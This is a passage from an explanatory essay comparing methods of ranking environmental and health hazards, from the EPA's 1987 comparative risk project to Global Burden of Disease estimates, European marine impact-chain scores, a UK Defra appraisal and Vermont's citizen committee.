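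These two adjustments are hard to reconcile. The workers' estimate was incomplete and therefore probably too low, which is a good reason to raise it. But the ozone estimate could have been too high or too low, and that uncertainty does not by itself reduce expected harm.

Some of the agency's smaller estimates are striking given the public concern described earlier. Routine emissions from nuclear power plants caused an estimated 0.04 fatal cancers a year. Radioactive material from coal plants caused 1.3, and natural radiation from building materials such as brick caused roughly 200 to 280. The nuclear estimate excludes accidents, which are what most people fear.

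Members accepted that the order rested mainly on their own opinion and that a different group might have ranked the problems somewhat differently. Some were uneasy about giving each problem a number, because nobody could confidently rank two or three neighbouring problems against each other. They agreed to the numbers on condition that the report stated the uncertainty clearly.

### Upper bounds, double counting and individual risk

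The EPA intended its potency estimates as plausible upper limits, so true risks were unlikely to be higher and might be much lower. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the ranking would not change, but the errors differ from one substance to another. For example, the agency revised its potency estimate for swallowed arsenic to about a tenth of the old figure. That revision alone cut the estimate for waste from smelting and refining metals from 112 cases a year to about 11.

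The true risk can also exceed the upper limit this kind of model gives. Researchers who extrapolated from smokers to people breathing second-hand smoke got a potency a tenth of the one the group used, and it did not fit the lung cancer rates observed in non-smokers. The risk per unit seems to level off at the large doses smokers take in, so extrapolating from them in a straight line underestimates the risk at low doses.

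Double counting was common. Fumes from a household solvent are both a consumer product risk and an indoor air risk, and radon that enters a house in tap water also counts as indoor radon. The group didn't rank two problems, pollution of wetlands and pollution of estuaries and coastal waters, because it had already counted most of their cancers elsewhere. Double counting matters more for a total than for a ranking, because a case can reasonably appear under each problem that contributes to it, but anyone who adds up the table will count that case twice.

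However, overlaps between categories can reveal errors. Most of the estimated cancers from inactive waste sites came from drinking contaminated groundwater, yet drinking water ranked below waste sites. The analysts calculated the two risks differently. For drinking water, they used contaminants that surveys had found in public supplies. For waste sites, they extrapolated to about 25,000 sites from 35, chosen only because risk assessments were available, and assumed that one in ten groundwater users within three miles of a site drank contaminated water. The waste-site method gave about 650 cancer cases a year from vinyl chloride, while the drinking-water method gave 40. Private wells, which the surveys didn't cover, may explain part of the gap. I would still trust the figure based on measurements more, and the EPA itself wrote that the number of assumptions in the waste calculation cast "great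 doubt" on its reliability.

The group ranked problems by the number of cases across the whole population, which can hide very high risks to a few people. Workers who applied pesticides often had an estimated lifetime cancer risk of one in ten, and their risk was typically 1,000 to 10,000 times that of people who ate the residues. Because there were few such workers and the whole country ate residues, applying pesticides ranked tenth, with about 100 cases a year, and residues ranked third, with 6,000. The EPA flagged problems with high individual risks in its table but did not estimate how many people faced them.

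### Hazards without data

One of the 31 problems covered pesticides with uses other than on crops, such as household products, hospital disinfectants and termite treatments. The EPA group had no exposure estimates for most of the household products or for the disinfectants, although air monitoring had found significant exposure in homes treated for termites. Members ranked the problem by comparing it with others one pair at a time and judging which was worse, then used that ranking to arrive at an estimate of 150 cases a year.

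New chemicals were harder to rank, since some did not yet exist. Companies notified the agency of about 1,800 a year and went on to make about half. Without case estimates for any of them, the group agreed that they posed a moderate risk and placed them 15th, just above town landfills and incinerators. It could reason partly by analogy, because a new chemical usually replaces an old one and reaches people by the same routes. Most new chemicals had few customers and did not stay on the market long. The agency's screening had restricted or stopped more than 100 possible carcinogens in six years, so new chemicals might lower the overall risk as they replaced older, unscreened ones. But the screening was based on a chemical's third year on sale, and use could grow greatly after that.

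The group faced much the same dilemma with biotechnology and had even less information. It knew of no bioengineered substance that caused cancer, so it put biotechnology in the bottom category, for problems with no identified cancer risk. That category also included global warming, because nobody knew of a way for it to cause cancer, and "other air pollutants", because the group had by definition counted every cancer-causing outdoor pollutant elsewhere. The category therefore included both problems that probably caused no cancer and biotechnology, which nobody had been able to study.

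The task force's group on illnesses other than cancer left new chemicals and biotechnology unranked, according to the EPA. That seems the safer choice, because readers can easily mistake a bottom ranking for a finding of safety.

### Illnesses other than cancer

The non-cancer group had a more basic problem because there was no accepted way to add up harms as different as stained teeth and fatal poisoning. It also could not simply multiply dose by potency, because most of these illnesses are thought to occur only above a threshold dose. EPA programmes usually estimated a safe dose and checked whether people exceeded it, which shows who might be in danger but not how many will fall ill.

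The EPA group scored a few chemicals from each problem for severity, potency and exposure, and sorted the problems into high, medium and low risk. This ranking differed greatly from the cancer list. Common outdoor air pollutants, 22nd for cancer, ranked high, mainly because of ozone and acid particles. Accidental releases of toxic chemicals, 25th for cancer, also ranked high. Indoor radon ranked only medium, and hazardous waste sites ranked low. Drinking water ranked high, but chiefly because of lead pipes, germs and disinfection by-products, not chemicals from waste.

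Missing data affected this list too. Four problems, including workers' exposure and pesticide residues on food, could rank as high or medium depending on how the group scaled up from the chemicals it had studied. The group placed all four in the high class, partly because it had covered so little of each problem.

### Attributable burden

Health researchers now have a common unit for different illnesses. They usually start with the disease in a population and work out what share of it to attribute to each risk factor, as the Global Burden of Disease study does, whereas the EPA group started with a substance and estimated the cases it would cause. The study's latest results are in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, by Hay, Ong, Santomauro and colleagues (2025).

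The method needs four inputs: exposure, relative risk, a reference level and the total burden of each disease. The researchers estimate exposure from surveys, studies and, for outdoor air, satellite data. Relative risk is how many times as likely a disease is at a given exposure as at the reference level. The reference level is the theoretically possible exposure that would do the least harm, which is zero for some risks and above zero for others.

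From the first three, the researchers calculate the population attributable fraction, the share of a disease that would not have occurred if everyone had been at the reference level. When exposure falls into a few levels, a standard form of the calculation is

$$\text{PAF} = \frac{\sum_i p_i R_i - 1}{\sum_i p_i R_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people at exposure level $i$ and $R_i$ is their relative risk. At the reference level $R_i$ is 1.

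In a hypothetical city with 10,000 deaths from heart disease a year, half the people breathe air at the reference level. Another 30% breathe dirtier air that gives them a relative risk of 1.2, and the remaining 20% have a relative risk of 1.5. The average relative risk is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.16, so the attributable fraction is 0.16 / 1.16, or about 14%. The attributable burden is about 1,380 deaths, which means the city would have had about 8,620 deaths if everyone had breathed air at the reference level.

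The common unit is the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, which is one lost year of healthy life. A death counts as the number of years a person of that age could still expect to live, according to a standard life table. An illness counts as the time people spend with it, multiplied by a disability weight for its severity. If someone dies with 30 expected years left, and 100 others live for a year with a condition weighted 0.1, the total is 30 + 10 = 40 DALYs. The 1987 non-cancer group had no comparable unit. The ranking now depends partly on the disability weights, but anyone can see and dispute them.

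Attributable burdens can add up to more than the total, for the same reason that double counting arose in 1987. Smoking and radon together cause many lung cancers that neither would have caused alone, and each of these cases can be counted in full under both risks. In 2023, behavioural risks accounted for 808 million DALYs, metabolic risks such as high blood pressure for 507 million, and environmental and occupational risks for 445 million. These add up to 1.76 billion, but Hay and colleagues put the combined burden at 1.27 billion. To calculate this, they had to estimate how risks act through one another, and they assumed that joint risks multiply, which may not be true of every pair.

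### Air pollution and other environmental risks in 2023

The world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, with a 95% interval of 2.57 to 3.08 billion. Environmental and occupational risks accounted for 16.0% of them (14.1–18.0%). These are some of the largest, from Hay and colleagues:

| Risk factor | Share of all DALYs | 95% interval | Rank | 95% interval for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle pollution, indoors and outdoors | 8.2% | 6.7–9.7% | 2 | 1–2 |
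| Lead exposure | 2.6% | 1.9–3.3% | 10 | 8–12 |
| Injuries at work | 1.5% | 1.3–1.7% | 15 | 14–19 |
| Unsafe water source | 1.4% | 0.7–2.0% | 17 | 12–28 |
| Unsafe sanitation | 1.1% | 0.8–1.4% | 22 | 17–27 |
| Nowhere to wash hands | 0.8% | −0.3–1.9% | 24 | 12–53 |
| Low temperature | 0.8% | 0.7–1.0% | 26 | 21–30 |
| High temperature | 0.6% | 0.5–0.8% | 29 | 24–35 |

Particle pollution accounted for about 230 million DALYs. The Health Effects Institute's figure of 7.9 million deaths from polluted air in the same year is also an attributable burden, but measured in deaths. Only high blood pressure ranked above particle pollution, at 8.4% (6.9–10.0%), and their intervals overlap so much that either could be first. The estimate for lack of handwashing facilities is much less certain. Its interval includes negative values, which would mean that having nowhere to wash protects people, and its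 rank could be anywhere from 12th to 53rd.

In 2010 particle pollution ranked first, at 9.3%. A single figure for air pollution doesn't show that people's exposure to smoke from household fuels has since fallen by about 3.2% a year, while their exposure to outdoor particles has risen by about 1.2% a year.

It also hides where the harm falls. Particle pollution was the leading risk in the two least developed of the study's five groups of countries, while high blood pressure led in the other three. Particle pollution caused about 10,200 age-adjusted DALYs per 100,000 people in the Solomon Islands and about 6,100 in Bangladesh. Indoor radon, which the EPA ranked joint first for cancer in the United States in 1987, is not among the world's 25 leading risks. The newer list covers every country and every kind of illness, so radon's absence doesn't show that the EPA was wrong.

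### Causal evidence and missing harms

Both methods assume that the exposure causes the harm. The attributable fraction formula gives a number for anything that is correlated with a disease. People who carry cigarette lighters get more lung cancer, so a careless analyst could attribute thousands of deaths to lighters. Randomised trials are the best protection against this mistake, but researchers can rarely run them for pollution. Hay and colleagues use trials and studies that follow people over time, and sometimes fall back on studies that compare patients with healthy people. They also grade the evidence for many risk-disease pairs from one to five stars.

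In animal experiments like the EPA's, an experimenter who doses some rats and not others can be fairly sure what caused the tumours, but has to guess whether people would get them. Some effects seen in animals, such as liver tumours in mice, are rare in humans. Radon was unusual because there was evidence from both animals and people.

New evidence can change an attributable burden even if exposure stays the same. In the latest round, the researchers added 50 pairs of risks and diseases, including particle pollution and dementia, and recalculated the burden for every year back to 1990. Earlier totals for air pollution did not include dementia. The researchers expect that they are still missing some links, which would make the current totals too low.

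The intervals also leave out some uncertainty. With few exceptions, the researchers assume that a given exposure raises risk by the same proportion in every country and year, though they accept that this is unlikely to hold in all cases. For other risks analysed with the same newer method as tobacco, they widen the interval when studies disagree for unexplained reasons. They do not do this for tobacco because the wide intervals had raised concerns about how policymakers would read them. Smoking's interval of 4.8–7.1% is therefore not quite comparable with that of air pollution.

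An attributable burden also differs from the harm that action could now prevent. Much of today's lead burden comes from lead that built up in people's bones before countries removed it from petrol. Cleaning up every remaining source would not undo that damage, though it would protect children born later.

Neither method covers damage to ecosystems or property. Global warming, for example, was in the bottom class for cancer but ranked high for ecological risk in the same 1987 project. Rare disasters are another gap. In the invented town described earlier, a toxic cloud escapes from the warehouse once in 200 years. Researchers calculating the warehouse's attributable burden would find no deaths in almost every year, although the expected toll is 0.2 a year. Attributing past disease to its causes works well for continual harm, such as illness from smoke, but it gives zero for a hazard that has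 not yet hurt anyone.

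## Ranking hazards by the likely effects of each pressure

Researchers can attribute deaths to smoke because countries record deaths and their causes. Nobody keeps a similar record of damage to lakes, forests or seabeds, so ecologists who rank hazards usually work forwards from the cause. They list the activities that could do harm, identify the pressures each one creates, and judge how likely and how serious each pressure's effect is on each part of the environment it reaches. They call the route from one activity, through one pressure, to one part of the environment an *impact chain*. For example, fishing boats drag nets that scrape the seabed, which harms the animals living in the sediment. Experts make most of the judgements, and the method produces ranks or scores instead of counts of harm.

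### The 1987 ecological ranking

One of the four groups on the EPA's 1987 task force ranked dangers to ecosystems. It had no accepted method to follow, because the agency had built its methods around human health. Tests of how a chemical affects a single species were little help, because losing one species can disrupt a whole ecosystem, while losing another sometimes changes little because a different species takes its place. The group therefore looked for changes in an ecosystem's structure and in its functions, such as the cycling of nutrients. It also considered how long the ecosystem would take to recover once the pressure stopped.

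The group dropped five of the 31 problems, including indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals, because they affected only human health or indoor spaces. After it merged several others, 22 remained. It then asked Cornell University's Ecosystems Research Center for help, and the centre brought together ten ecologists for two days in October 1986.

The ecologists decided they could not rank the problems on the EPA's list. One category combined lead, which does local damage, with acid rain, which crosses national borders. Toxic organic chemicals could come from 16 problems on the list. To rank them all, the ecologists would have needed to know what each pressure does to ecosystems and how much of it each source produces, and they felt qualified to judge only the effects.

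The ecologists made a grid of 26 pressures and 16 types of ecosystem. The pressures included acid deposition, heated water, pesticides and introduced species. Four of the ecosystem types were freshwater, four were wetlands, three were marine or estuarine and five were on land. For each combination, they recorded how intense the effect could be, how certain they were, and whether recovery would take years, decades, centuries or more than a thousand years. They also judged whether each pressure acts locally, across a region or on the whole biosphere.

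Heated water from power stations, for example, could have a medium effect on lakes, which would recover in years or decades. Greenhouse gases could have a high effect on forests, which would need centuries or longer to recover. The ecologists regarded both effects as certain or probable. They thought extra ultraviolet light from ozone depletion could also have a high effect, but they were much less sure.

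The grid covered what would happen if a pressure reached an ecosystem. EPA staff added the exposure, by writing a paper on each problem's sources, emissions and geographic reach. Members of the group then rated the problems high, medium or low. At a meeting in December they looked for clusters in the ratings by eye and talked until they reached a consensus. They agreed well on the three levels, but found it very hard to make finer distinctions. They ended with six groups and did not order the problems within each group:

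| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | Ozone depletion; global warming |
| 2 | Physical alteration of aquatic habitats; mining, oil and gas extraction |
| 3 | Common outdoor air pollutants; direct discharges to surface water; polluted runoff; pesticides |
| 4 | Toxic air pollutants |
| 5 | Contaminated sludge; inactive hazardous waste sites; municipal waste sites; other industrial waste sites; accidental toxic releases; oil spills; other groundwater contamination |
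| 6 (lowest risk) | Radiation other than radon; active hazardous waste sites; underground storage tanks |
| Unranked | New toxic chemicals; biotechnology; discarded plastics in the sea |

Global warming, for which the cancer group had identified no risk, is in the top group here. Oil spills are only in the fifth group because, although some can be spectacular, most are small and happen where the water dilutes them quickly. Municipal and industrial waste sites each do only local damage, but they ranked higher because the country had over 16,000 municipal landfills and almost 200,000 industrial disposal sites.

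The group left three problems unranked because it knew too little about them. Discarded plastics killed fish and dolphins, but nobody could tell whether the deaths were reducing populations. The biotechnology products the EPA had reviewed posed very little risk, yet an engineered organism with a competitive advantage could do significant harm if it escaped control.

The EPA group did not treat uncertainty consistently. The Cornell ecologists had put biotechnology and ultraviolet light from ozone depletion in the same category, for pressures with unknown but potentially very important effects. The EPA group ranked ozone depletion joint first, arguing that the severity, global scale and irreversibility of the damage outweighed the scientific uncertainty, but it left biotechnology out. One could defend the difference on the grounds that industry was already releasing ozone-depleting gases, while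 harm from biotechnology depended on an escape that might never happen. The cancer group, by contrast, had moved ozone depletion down its ranking because of the uncertainty.

### Visible problems and missing ones

The group warned that its method, which relied on debate and personal judgement, gave a lot of weight to visibility, so visible issues might "float to the top" while less visible ones went unaddressed. It still believed that a more scientific analysis of the same list would change little, except perhaps among the lower ranks.

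The group's own first attempt casts doubt on that confidence. In a quick preliminary rating, members rated the overall risk as low for ozone depletion, medium for global warming and high for inactive hazardous waste sites. In the final ranking, ozone depletion and global warming were in the top group and inactive waste sites were in the fifth. Waste sites were then the environmental problem that most worried the public, so their visibility may well have influenced the first rating. If so, several months of reading and advice from outside ecologists corrected much of that influence. But since the ranking changed this much, better data might have changed it again.

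Some serious threats could not rank highly because they were not on the list. The group concluded that physical alteration of habitat was the greatest threat to ecosystems, but the list covered mainly aquatic habitats. It omitted the conversion of wild land to farms and cities, logging policy in national forests and the introduction of foreign species, because the EPA had no direct authority over them. The group also did not rank ocean dumping, which it accidentally dropped when redefining another category.

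The ranks also depended on how broadly the list defined each problem. It divided waste disposal on land into several kinds of site, which lowered the rank of each, but treated all toxic air pollutants as one problem. The group also ranked global warming and ozone depletion highly partly because they are difficult to control. A harm that is difficult to control may well grow, but it would be clearer to estimate that future growth directly.

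### Scoring impact chains in European seas

In *An exposure-effect approach for evaluating ecosystem-wide risks from human activities* (2015), Knights, Piet and colleagues turned judgements of this kind into numbers for the north-east Atlantic, the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. They began with 17 sectors (such as fishing, shipping and tourism), 23 pressures and 11 parts of the ecosystem (such as seabirds and deep-sea fish). From a review of published research, they identified 4,320 possible impact chains linking these. They removed chains for sectors that did not operate in a particular sea, which left 3,347.

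Forty specialists from 13 countries then rated the chains, with a literature review to hand. The specialists for each sea had to agree on five ratings per chain:

| Criterion | Ratings and scores |
|---|---|
| Extent: share of the habitat or species that the activity overlaps | 50% or more: 1; 5–50%: 0.37; under 5%: 0.03 |
| Frequency: months a year in which the pressure occurs | All year: 1; up to 8: 0.67; up to 4: 0.33; up to 1: 0.08 |
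| Severity of each interaction | Acute: 1; chronic: 0.125; low: 0.01 |
| Persistence: how long the pressure lasts after the activity stops | Over 100 years: 1; 10–100: 0.55; 2–10: 0.06; under 2: 0.01 |
| Recovery: how long the habitat or species then needs | Over 100 years: 1; 10–100: 0.55; 2–10: 0.06; under 2: 0.01 |

Each severity score is 1 divided by the number of interactions needed to do severe damage. An acute pressure needs only one interaction. The researchers assumed that a chronic pressure needs eight, which gives a score of 0.125. They expected no severe damage from a low-severity pressure, but assumed as a precaution that it would occur after 100 interactions.

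The first three scores combine into impact risk and the other two into recovery lag:

$$\text{impact risk} = \text{extent} \times \text{frequency} \times \text{severity}$$

$$\text{recovery lag} = \text{persistence} \times \text{recovery}$$

Suppose specialists are rating the chain linking fishing, the removal of fish and species that live near the seabed. They judge that fishing overlaps more than half of the fish's range (1), lasts up to eight months a year (0.67) and kills a large proportion of the fish exposed to it (1). The impact risk is 1 × 0.67 × 1 = 0.67. The pressure ends soon after the boats stop (0.01), but the population needs 10 to 100 years to recover (0.55), so the recovery lag is 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055. Knights and colleagues also express the lag as a minimum time by adding the years, which here are one for the pressure to end and ten for the fish to recover, giving 11 years.

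Suppose that ships have brought a foreign species into a small part of a habitat (0.03), where it is present all year (1) and does chronic damage (0.125). The impact risk is 0.00375, nearly 180 times lower. But people can rarely remove an invasive species from the sea. If it stays for a century and the habitat then takes two more years to recover, the minimum recovery time is 102 years. The researchers kept the two scores separate, so a manager who ranked chains by impact risk alone would ignore how long the damage lasts. An estimate of expected harm over a century would have to include that duration.

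The formula for impact risk resembles that for expected harm. Extent takes the place of the number of people reached, frequency is how often the pressure occurs, and severity covers both the chance and the size of the effect. However, a score of 0.67 has no unit, such as fish or hectares, so nobody can compare it with a number of deaths. Multiplying by frequency is also questionable for acute pressures. If one interaction does severe damage, a pressure that occurs for a month each year may be nearly as harmful as one that occurs all year, yet its score is one-twelfth as high.

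The method also assumes that the pressure is happening now. Knights and colleagues recommend it for continuing activities, and recommend an approach based on likelihood and consequence for rare or unpredictable events. Their scores are much better suited to small weekly leaks from an oil platform than to the chance that it might explode.

### What the scores showed

Most chains scored very low. The median impact risk was between 0.003 and 0.013, depending on the sea, and 99% of chains were below 0.05. Fishing posed the greatest risk of any sector, with several very high scores in every sea. The removal of species scored highest among pressures, at 0.51–0.69. Those figures appear to be on a logarithmic scale, ln(1 + impact risk), whose maximum is 0.69. The original scores would then be between 0.67 and 1, which matches the researchers' description of these chains as widespread, acute, and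 common or persistent.

Recovery times varied more. For 458 chains, or 14%, recovery would take over 100 years, and nearly every sector had at least one such chain. Physical pressures such as noise and scraping usually had minimum recovery times of 1 to 11 years, while invasive species, litter and radioactive substances had recovery times of over 100 years. Recovery from fertiliser and other nutrients would take at least 11 years in the Baltic, but only two or three in the other seas.

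The researchers scored only direct effects, although they thought the indirect effects were numerous and of greater concern. Nutrients therefore scored low in the Baltic, where they do little direct harm. That score is probably too low, because sediments can go on releasing nutrients for decades after the discharges stop.

For industrial chemicals, the scores could instead exaggerate the effect, because they had no separate rating for intensity, such as the concentration of a chemical in the water. Many chemicals are widespread at concentrations too low to cause harm, but they could still score highly on extent and frequency. A large spill of one of these chemicals could be catastrophic, but the scores did not estimate how likely that was.

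### A network of 22,316 chains

In *Exploring variability in environmental impact risk from human activities across aquatic ecosystems*, Borgwardt, Robinson and colleagues (2019) extended the method to rivers, lakes and wetlands. They linked 45 activities to 82 parts of ecosystems through 31 pressures, which produced 22,316 impact chains. The chains came from seven places of very different sizes, including the North Sea, the Danube basin and a channel in the Azores. They included only activities that people could manage locally, so they left out climate change.

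Energy production, including hydropower, wind farms, and oil and gas, was an important source of risk in both fresh and salt water. Fishing mattered most at sea. In fresh water, the main risks came from engineering works such as flood defences and the conversion of wetlands to other uses. Places where one kind of ecosystem meets another, such as riverbanks and estuaries, had some of the highest scores. Research activities also scored very high on average, especially in coastal and marine waters. This surprising result is a reason to look at the chains behind an average before acting on it.

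The scores are not directly comparable with those of the earlier study, because Borgwardt and colleagues changed the formula. They rated extent, dispersal, frequency and persistence, and took the average of the four as exposure, $E$. Severity alone gave the consequence, $C$. They then treated the two as coordinates on a graph and measured the distance from the origin:

$$\text{impact risk} = \frac{\sqrt{E^2 + C^2}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

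Dividing by √2 keeps the score between 0 and 1. (The formula as printed subtracts 1 from both $E$ and $C$. With scores that run from 0 to 1, this would put the most harmful chains last, so it is probably a slip.)

The researchers chose distance because it gives higher, more cautious scores than multiplication. But it can give a high score to a pressure that does almost no harm. For a pressure that is present everywhere, all the time, with a severity of only 0.01, multiplying exposure by severity gives 0.01, while the distance formula gives about 0.71. Multiplication is closer to expected harm, because a pressure with no effect does no harm however many places it reaches.

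Activities with more connections to the ecosystem tended to have higher total risk. The correlation was 0.61 in coastal waters and 0.91 for mobile animals such as fish and birds. Borgwardt and colleagues suggest that managers start with highly connected activities. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, however, because every extra chain adds to the total risk.

### Adding or averaging the chains

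To rank sectors or species, researchers have to combine the scores of many chains. Suppose seals face two chains, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The total is 0.8 and the average is 0.4. If someone discovers a third chain with a score of 0.01, the total rises to 0.81 but the average falls to 0.27. A ranking by averages would move the seals down, even though they are in slightly more danger than researchers had thought.

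Piet and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological risk assessments to guide decision-making*, tested how much this choice matters with data from European seas. For sectors it made little difference, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two rankings. For pressures the correlation was 0.61, and for parts of the ecosystem it was only 0.31. These are six of the 11 parts:

| | Impact chains | Rank by average | Rank by sum |
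|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea fish | 21 | 1 | 9 |
| Sediment below the tide line | 126 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish living near the seabed | 130 | 3 | 2 |
| Deep seabed | 28 | 4 | 11 |
| Open-water fish | 130 | 6 | 3 |
| Marine mammals and reptiles | 109 | 10 | 6 |

Almost all of the disagreement comes from the two deep-sea parts. The correlation for the other nine parts is 0.90. Few activities reach the deep sea, so it has few chains, and a handful of high scores is enough to raise its average. Elsewhere, dozens of low-scoring chains pull the average down. When Piet and colleagues averaged only the 25 highest-scoring chains for each part, deep-sea fish fell from first place to fifth.

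The sum is the better guide to expected harm because harms from separate chains add up. The average shows only how bad a typical chain is. However, the sum depends on how researchers divide the list into categories. Agriculture, land-based industry and waste water treatment ranked 4th, 6th and 12th by sum, but combined as "land-based activities" they ranked 3rd, even after the researchers removed duplicate chains. The higher rank is not exactly a mistake, since the larger category does include more harm. But someone could move a sector up or down the ranking by merging or splitting categories, and Piet and colleagues warn about such manipulation.

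The list of things affected has a similar influence. It included three kinds of fish but only one entry for all seabirds, so a pressure that harms every kind of fish can add three scores to a sector's total, while one that harms every kind of seabird adds one. This unintentionally gives fish roughly three times as much weight as seabirds.

The choice between averages and sums also changes the advice to managers. Species removal ranks first by both methods, which supports tighter control of fishing. By average, collisions and organic matter come next, so managers might protect marine mammals from ships and seabirds from wind turbines, and reduce organic waste from farms. By sum, synthetic chemicals and litter come next, so managers would focus on oil and gas, factories and dumping at sea. Piet and colleagues conclude that no single method suits every purpose, but they prefer sums for judging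 how much risk a proposed measure would remove.

### Testing the scores

Piet and colleagues also tried equally spaced scores. For extent, they replaced 0.03, 0.37 and 1 with 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and they did the same for frequency and severity. Fishing and shipping had the highest average risk with the original scores, but fell to 13th and 14th of 17 sectors with equal spacing, while aquaculture came first. With equal spacing, a pressure that touches a tiny part of a habitat gets a third of the extent score of one that covers most of it, instead of 3%, so minor pressures count for much more.

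The researchers preferred the original scores, partly because those scores represent the categories better and partly because the results agree with published evidence that fishing does the most damage to marine life. The first reason is stronger, because the specialists who rated the chains had read much of the same literature, so it is not surprising that their ratings agree with it. And if researchers choose a scoring system because it ranks fishing first, they cannot use that ranking as independent support for the system.

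A better test would use damage the specialists had not seen. For example, researchers could score the chains for several bays, then measure each bay's fish stocks and seabed life to check whether the highest-scoring bays were in the worst condition. They could also look for improvement after a ban on one activity. Agreement with the literature is a weaker check, but it can expose a scoring system that gives absurd results.

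### Twelve British environmental risks

The UK's environment department, Defra, wanted to compare a more varied set of risks across its policies on floods, animal diseases, pollution and new technologies. In *Validating the strategic risk appraisals of policy experts*, Dagonneau (2013) applied an existing appraisal method to 12 of these risks and compared published literature with expert interviews as sources of information.

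The risks were poor air quality, poor water quality, flooding, coastal erosion, bird flu, foot and mouth disease, bovine tuberculosis, pesticides, genetically modified organisms, engineered nanomaterials (manufactured materials with extremely small particles), loss of marine wildlife, and loss of other wildlife. The appraisal scored the environmental, economic and social impacts of each risk, added a written description, and then plotted the risk on a chart of impact against likelihood.

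Dagonneau could estimate impacts from the literature but found no usable data there on likelihood, so experts supplied the likelihoods for all 12 risks. The literature and the experts gave similar results on impact, but this agreement is limited support for the estimates because both drew on similar evidence and some of the comparisons may have involved as few as three experts. Publication delays may have caused some of the differences between them. Both sources also had gaps on social cohesion and economic services.

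Expected harm depends heavily on the missing likelihoods. *Engaging with comparative risk appraisals* (Rocks, Schubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that foot and mouth disease has cost Britain about £3 billion in lost livestock and £5 billion in indirect costs such as lost tourism. If an outbreak of that size had a 1% chance of happening during the appraisal period, the expected cost would be £80 million, rising to £800 million if the chance were 10%.

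The appraisal also covered only 12 to 18 months. About 2,000 properties were vulnerable to coastal erosion, and local authorities expected it to destroy about 200 over 20 years, which is 10 to 15 in the period of the appraisal. A short period makes sense for setting next year's budget, but it makes slow and permanent losses look small.

In 2012, Rocks and colleagues surveyed 2,065 people in England to find out whether the public saw the risks differently from the senior officials and technical policy staff who had made the expert assessment. Respondents read a short description of each risk and rated it. Their assessments differed from the experts' when they judged the risks one at a time, but they ranked the risks in a similar order to the experts when they could see all 12 together and adjust their ratings.

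Comparing risks side by side may therefore reduce disagreement between experts and the public. The descriptions probably helped too, since they gave people much of the information experts would use. The respondents came from a marketing company's database and were more likely than average to have a degree, so other groups might agree less.

On a scale of 1 to 7, flooding had the highest combined impact (5.0), followed by air quality (4.9) and water quality (4.8), with coastal erosion last (4.1). All the scores fall within one point of each other, so small changes could reorder the middle of the list. The order also depended on the kind of harm. Air quality ranked first for environmental and social impact but only around the middle for economic impact, where flooding and foot and mouth disease ranked highest.

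Respondents also rated how likely each risk was to affect them personally. Nanomaterials scored highest, at 2.8 out of 7, just ahead of air quality at 2.6. Yet respondents said they knew least about nanomaterials, and 22% could not tell whether they had ever experienced that risk. The ratings alone don't show whether the high score reflects how common nanomaterials are in consumer products or is a guess about something unfamiliar.

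## Ranking by informed panels of citizens and risk managers

Describing hazards side by side can bring the public's ranking closer to the experts', but people who agree on every fact may still disagree about which hazard is worse. In the invented town, the gas heaters kill 5 people a year and the warehouse is expected to kill 0.2. A resident who knows this could still rank the warehouse as worse without making a factual mistake, because one accident could kill 40 of the people downwind, who never agreed to live near toxic chemicals, can't make the place safer and may get nothing from its profits. Residents choose their own heaters, by contrast, and can buy alarms for them and get the warmth.

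The strongest objection to ranking by expected harm alone is that people may reasonably care about consent, fairness, control, catastrophe and who bears the harm. Their concern is then partly a value judgement, which better data can't correct. Fischhoff (2013), in *Setting Priorities among Risks*, lists such reasons for treating some deaths differently from others, and adds that every measure of risk has values built in. Suppose one hazard kills ten people who each had 8 years left, and another kills three who each had 60. The first is worse if we count deaths, but the second is worse if we count lost years of life (180 against 80). Choosing between the two counts means deciding whether a young person's death matters more.

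The objection has limits. A resident who ranks the warehouse first is in effect treating one death there as worse than 25 deaths from heaters. Some people would accept that on reflection, and others would probably change their minds. The objection also doesn't justify concern based on an error, such as the belief that homicide kills about as many people as stroke. Someone who answers "very worried" in a survey may be expressing a value, an error or both.

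### Vermont's citizen committee

One reply to the objection is that people can weigh their values openly once they share the same facts. Vermont tried this in 1990, in a project that its director, Minard (1991), describes in *A focus on risk*. Three groups of state employees studied the risks that environmental problems posed to health, ecosystems and quality of life. A committee of 20 citizens had the final say on which problems and methods to use in the study, and it ranked the problems. Members held public forums, took lessons from outside experts and spent a full weekend hearing the employees' findings.

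The project also informally asked Vermonters what worried them. Contaminated drinking water came first, and indoor air pollution (including radon) came last. After a year of study, the committee put indoor air pollution among the state's highest risks and drinking water somewhere in the middle. The state's budget matched the public's ranking much more closely than the committee's.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Minard does not report how the members would have ranked the problems at the start, so some of them may have disagreed with their neighbours all along. Vermont relied heavily on data from other projects for indoor air, so it did not independently confirm the danger. Like most such projects, Vermont's assessed the risk that remained after existing controls. People who named drinking water may have meant that keeping it clean was the most important job, which is compatible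 with a moderate remaining risk.

The committee took values into account by asking people why a problem worried them and using the answers to choose seven criteria for quality of life: aesthetics, recreation, economic well-being, fairness, future generations, sense of community and peace of mind. By these criteria, landfills were a problem more because they were ugly, unfair and disturbed people's peace of mind than because they harmed health or nature, and a count of illnesses would have missed most of these effects.

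Members then merged health, ecosystems and quality of life into one ranking by judgement, without a formula. Minard thought it wise to avoid formulas, as long as people could see which values the members considered most important. But without a formula, outsiders cannot easily check whether members applied their values consistently.

### Values in the choice of facts

Values influence a ranking even when panels are given the facts, because somebody has to choose and describe those facts. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, give the example of chlorine. Analysts could assess a narrow class of pollutants such as dioxins, or they could group together thousands of chlorine compounds and treat chlorine itself as the hazard. They make this choice before the ranking begins, and it has large consequences for the chemical industry. Minard similarly argues that using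 the EPA's method of estimating cancer risk implies a moral choice to overstate health risks when the data are uncertain. Konisky compared rankings of health risks and concluded that differences in project design profoundly affected the results.

This counter-reply is correct, but it is a reason to disclose the choices rather than to stop sharing facts. The National Academies' *Deliberation* argues that describing risk well takes both analysis and discussion. Fischhoff recommends including every outcome relevant to the decision, explaining the values behind each measure and making it easy to test whether a different choice would change the ranking. Panel members can then dispute the choices they see, but they will find it harder to notice a hazard or a kind of harm that the organisers left out.

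### The Carnegie Mellon method

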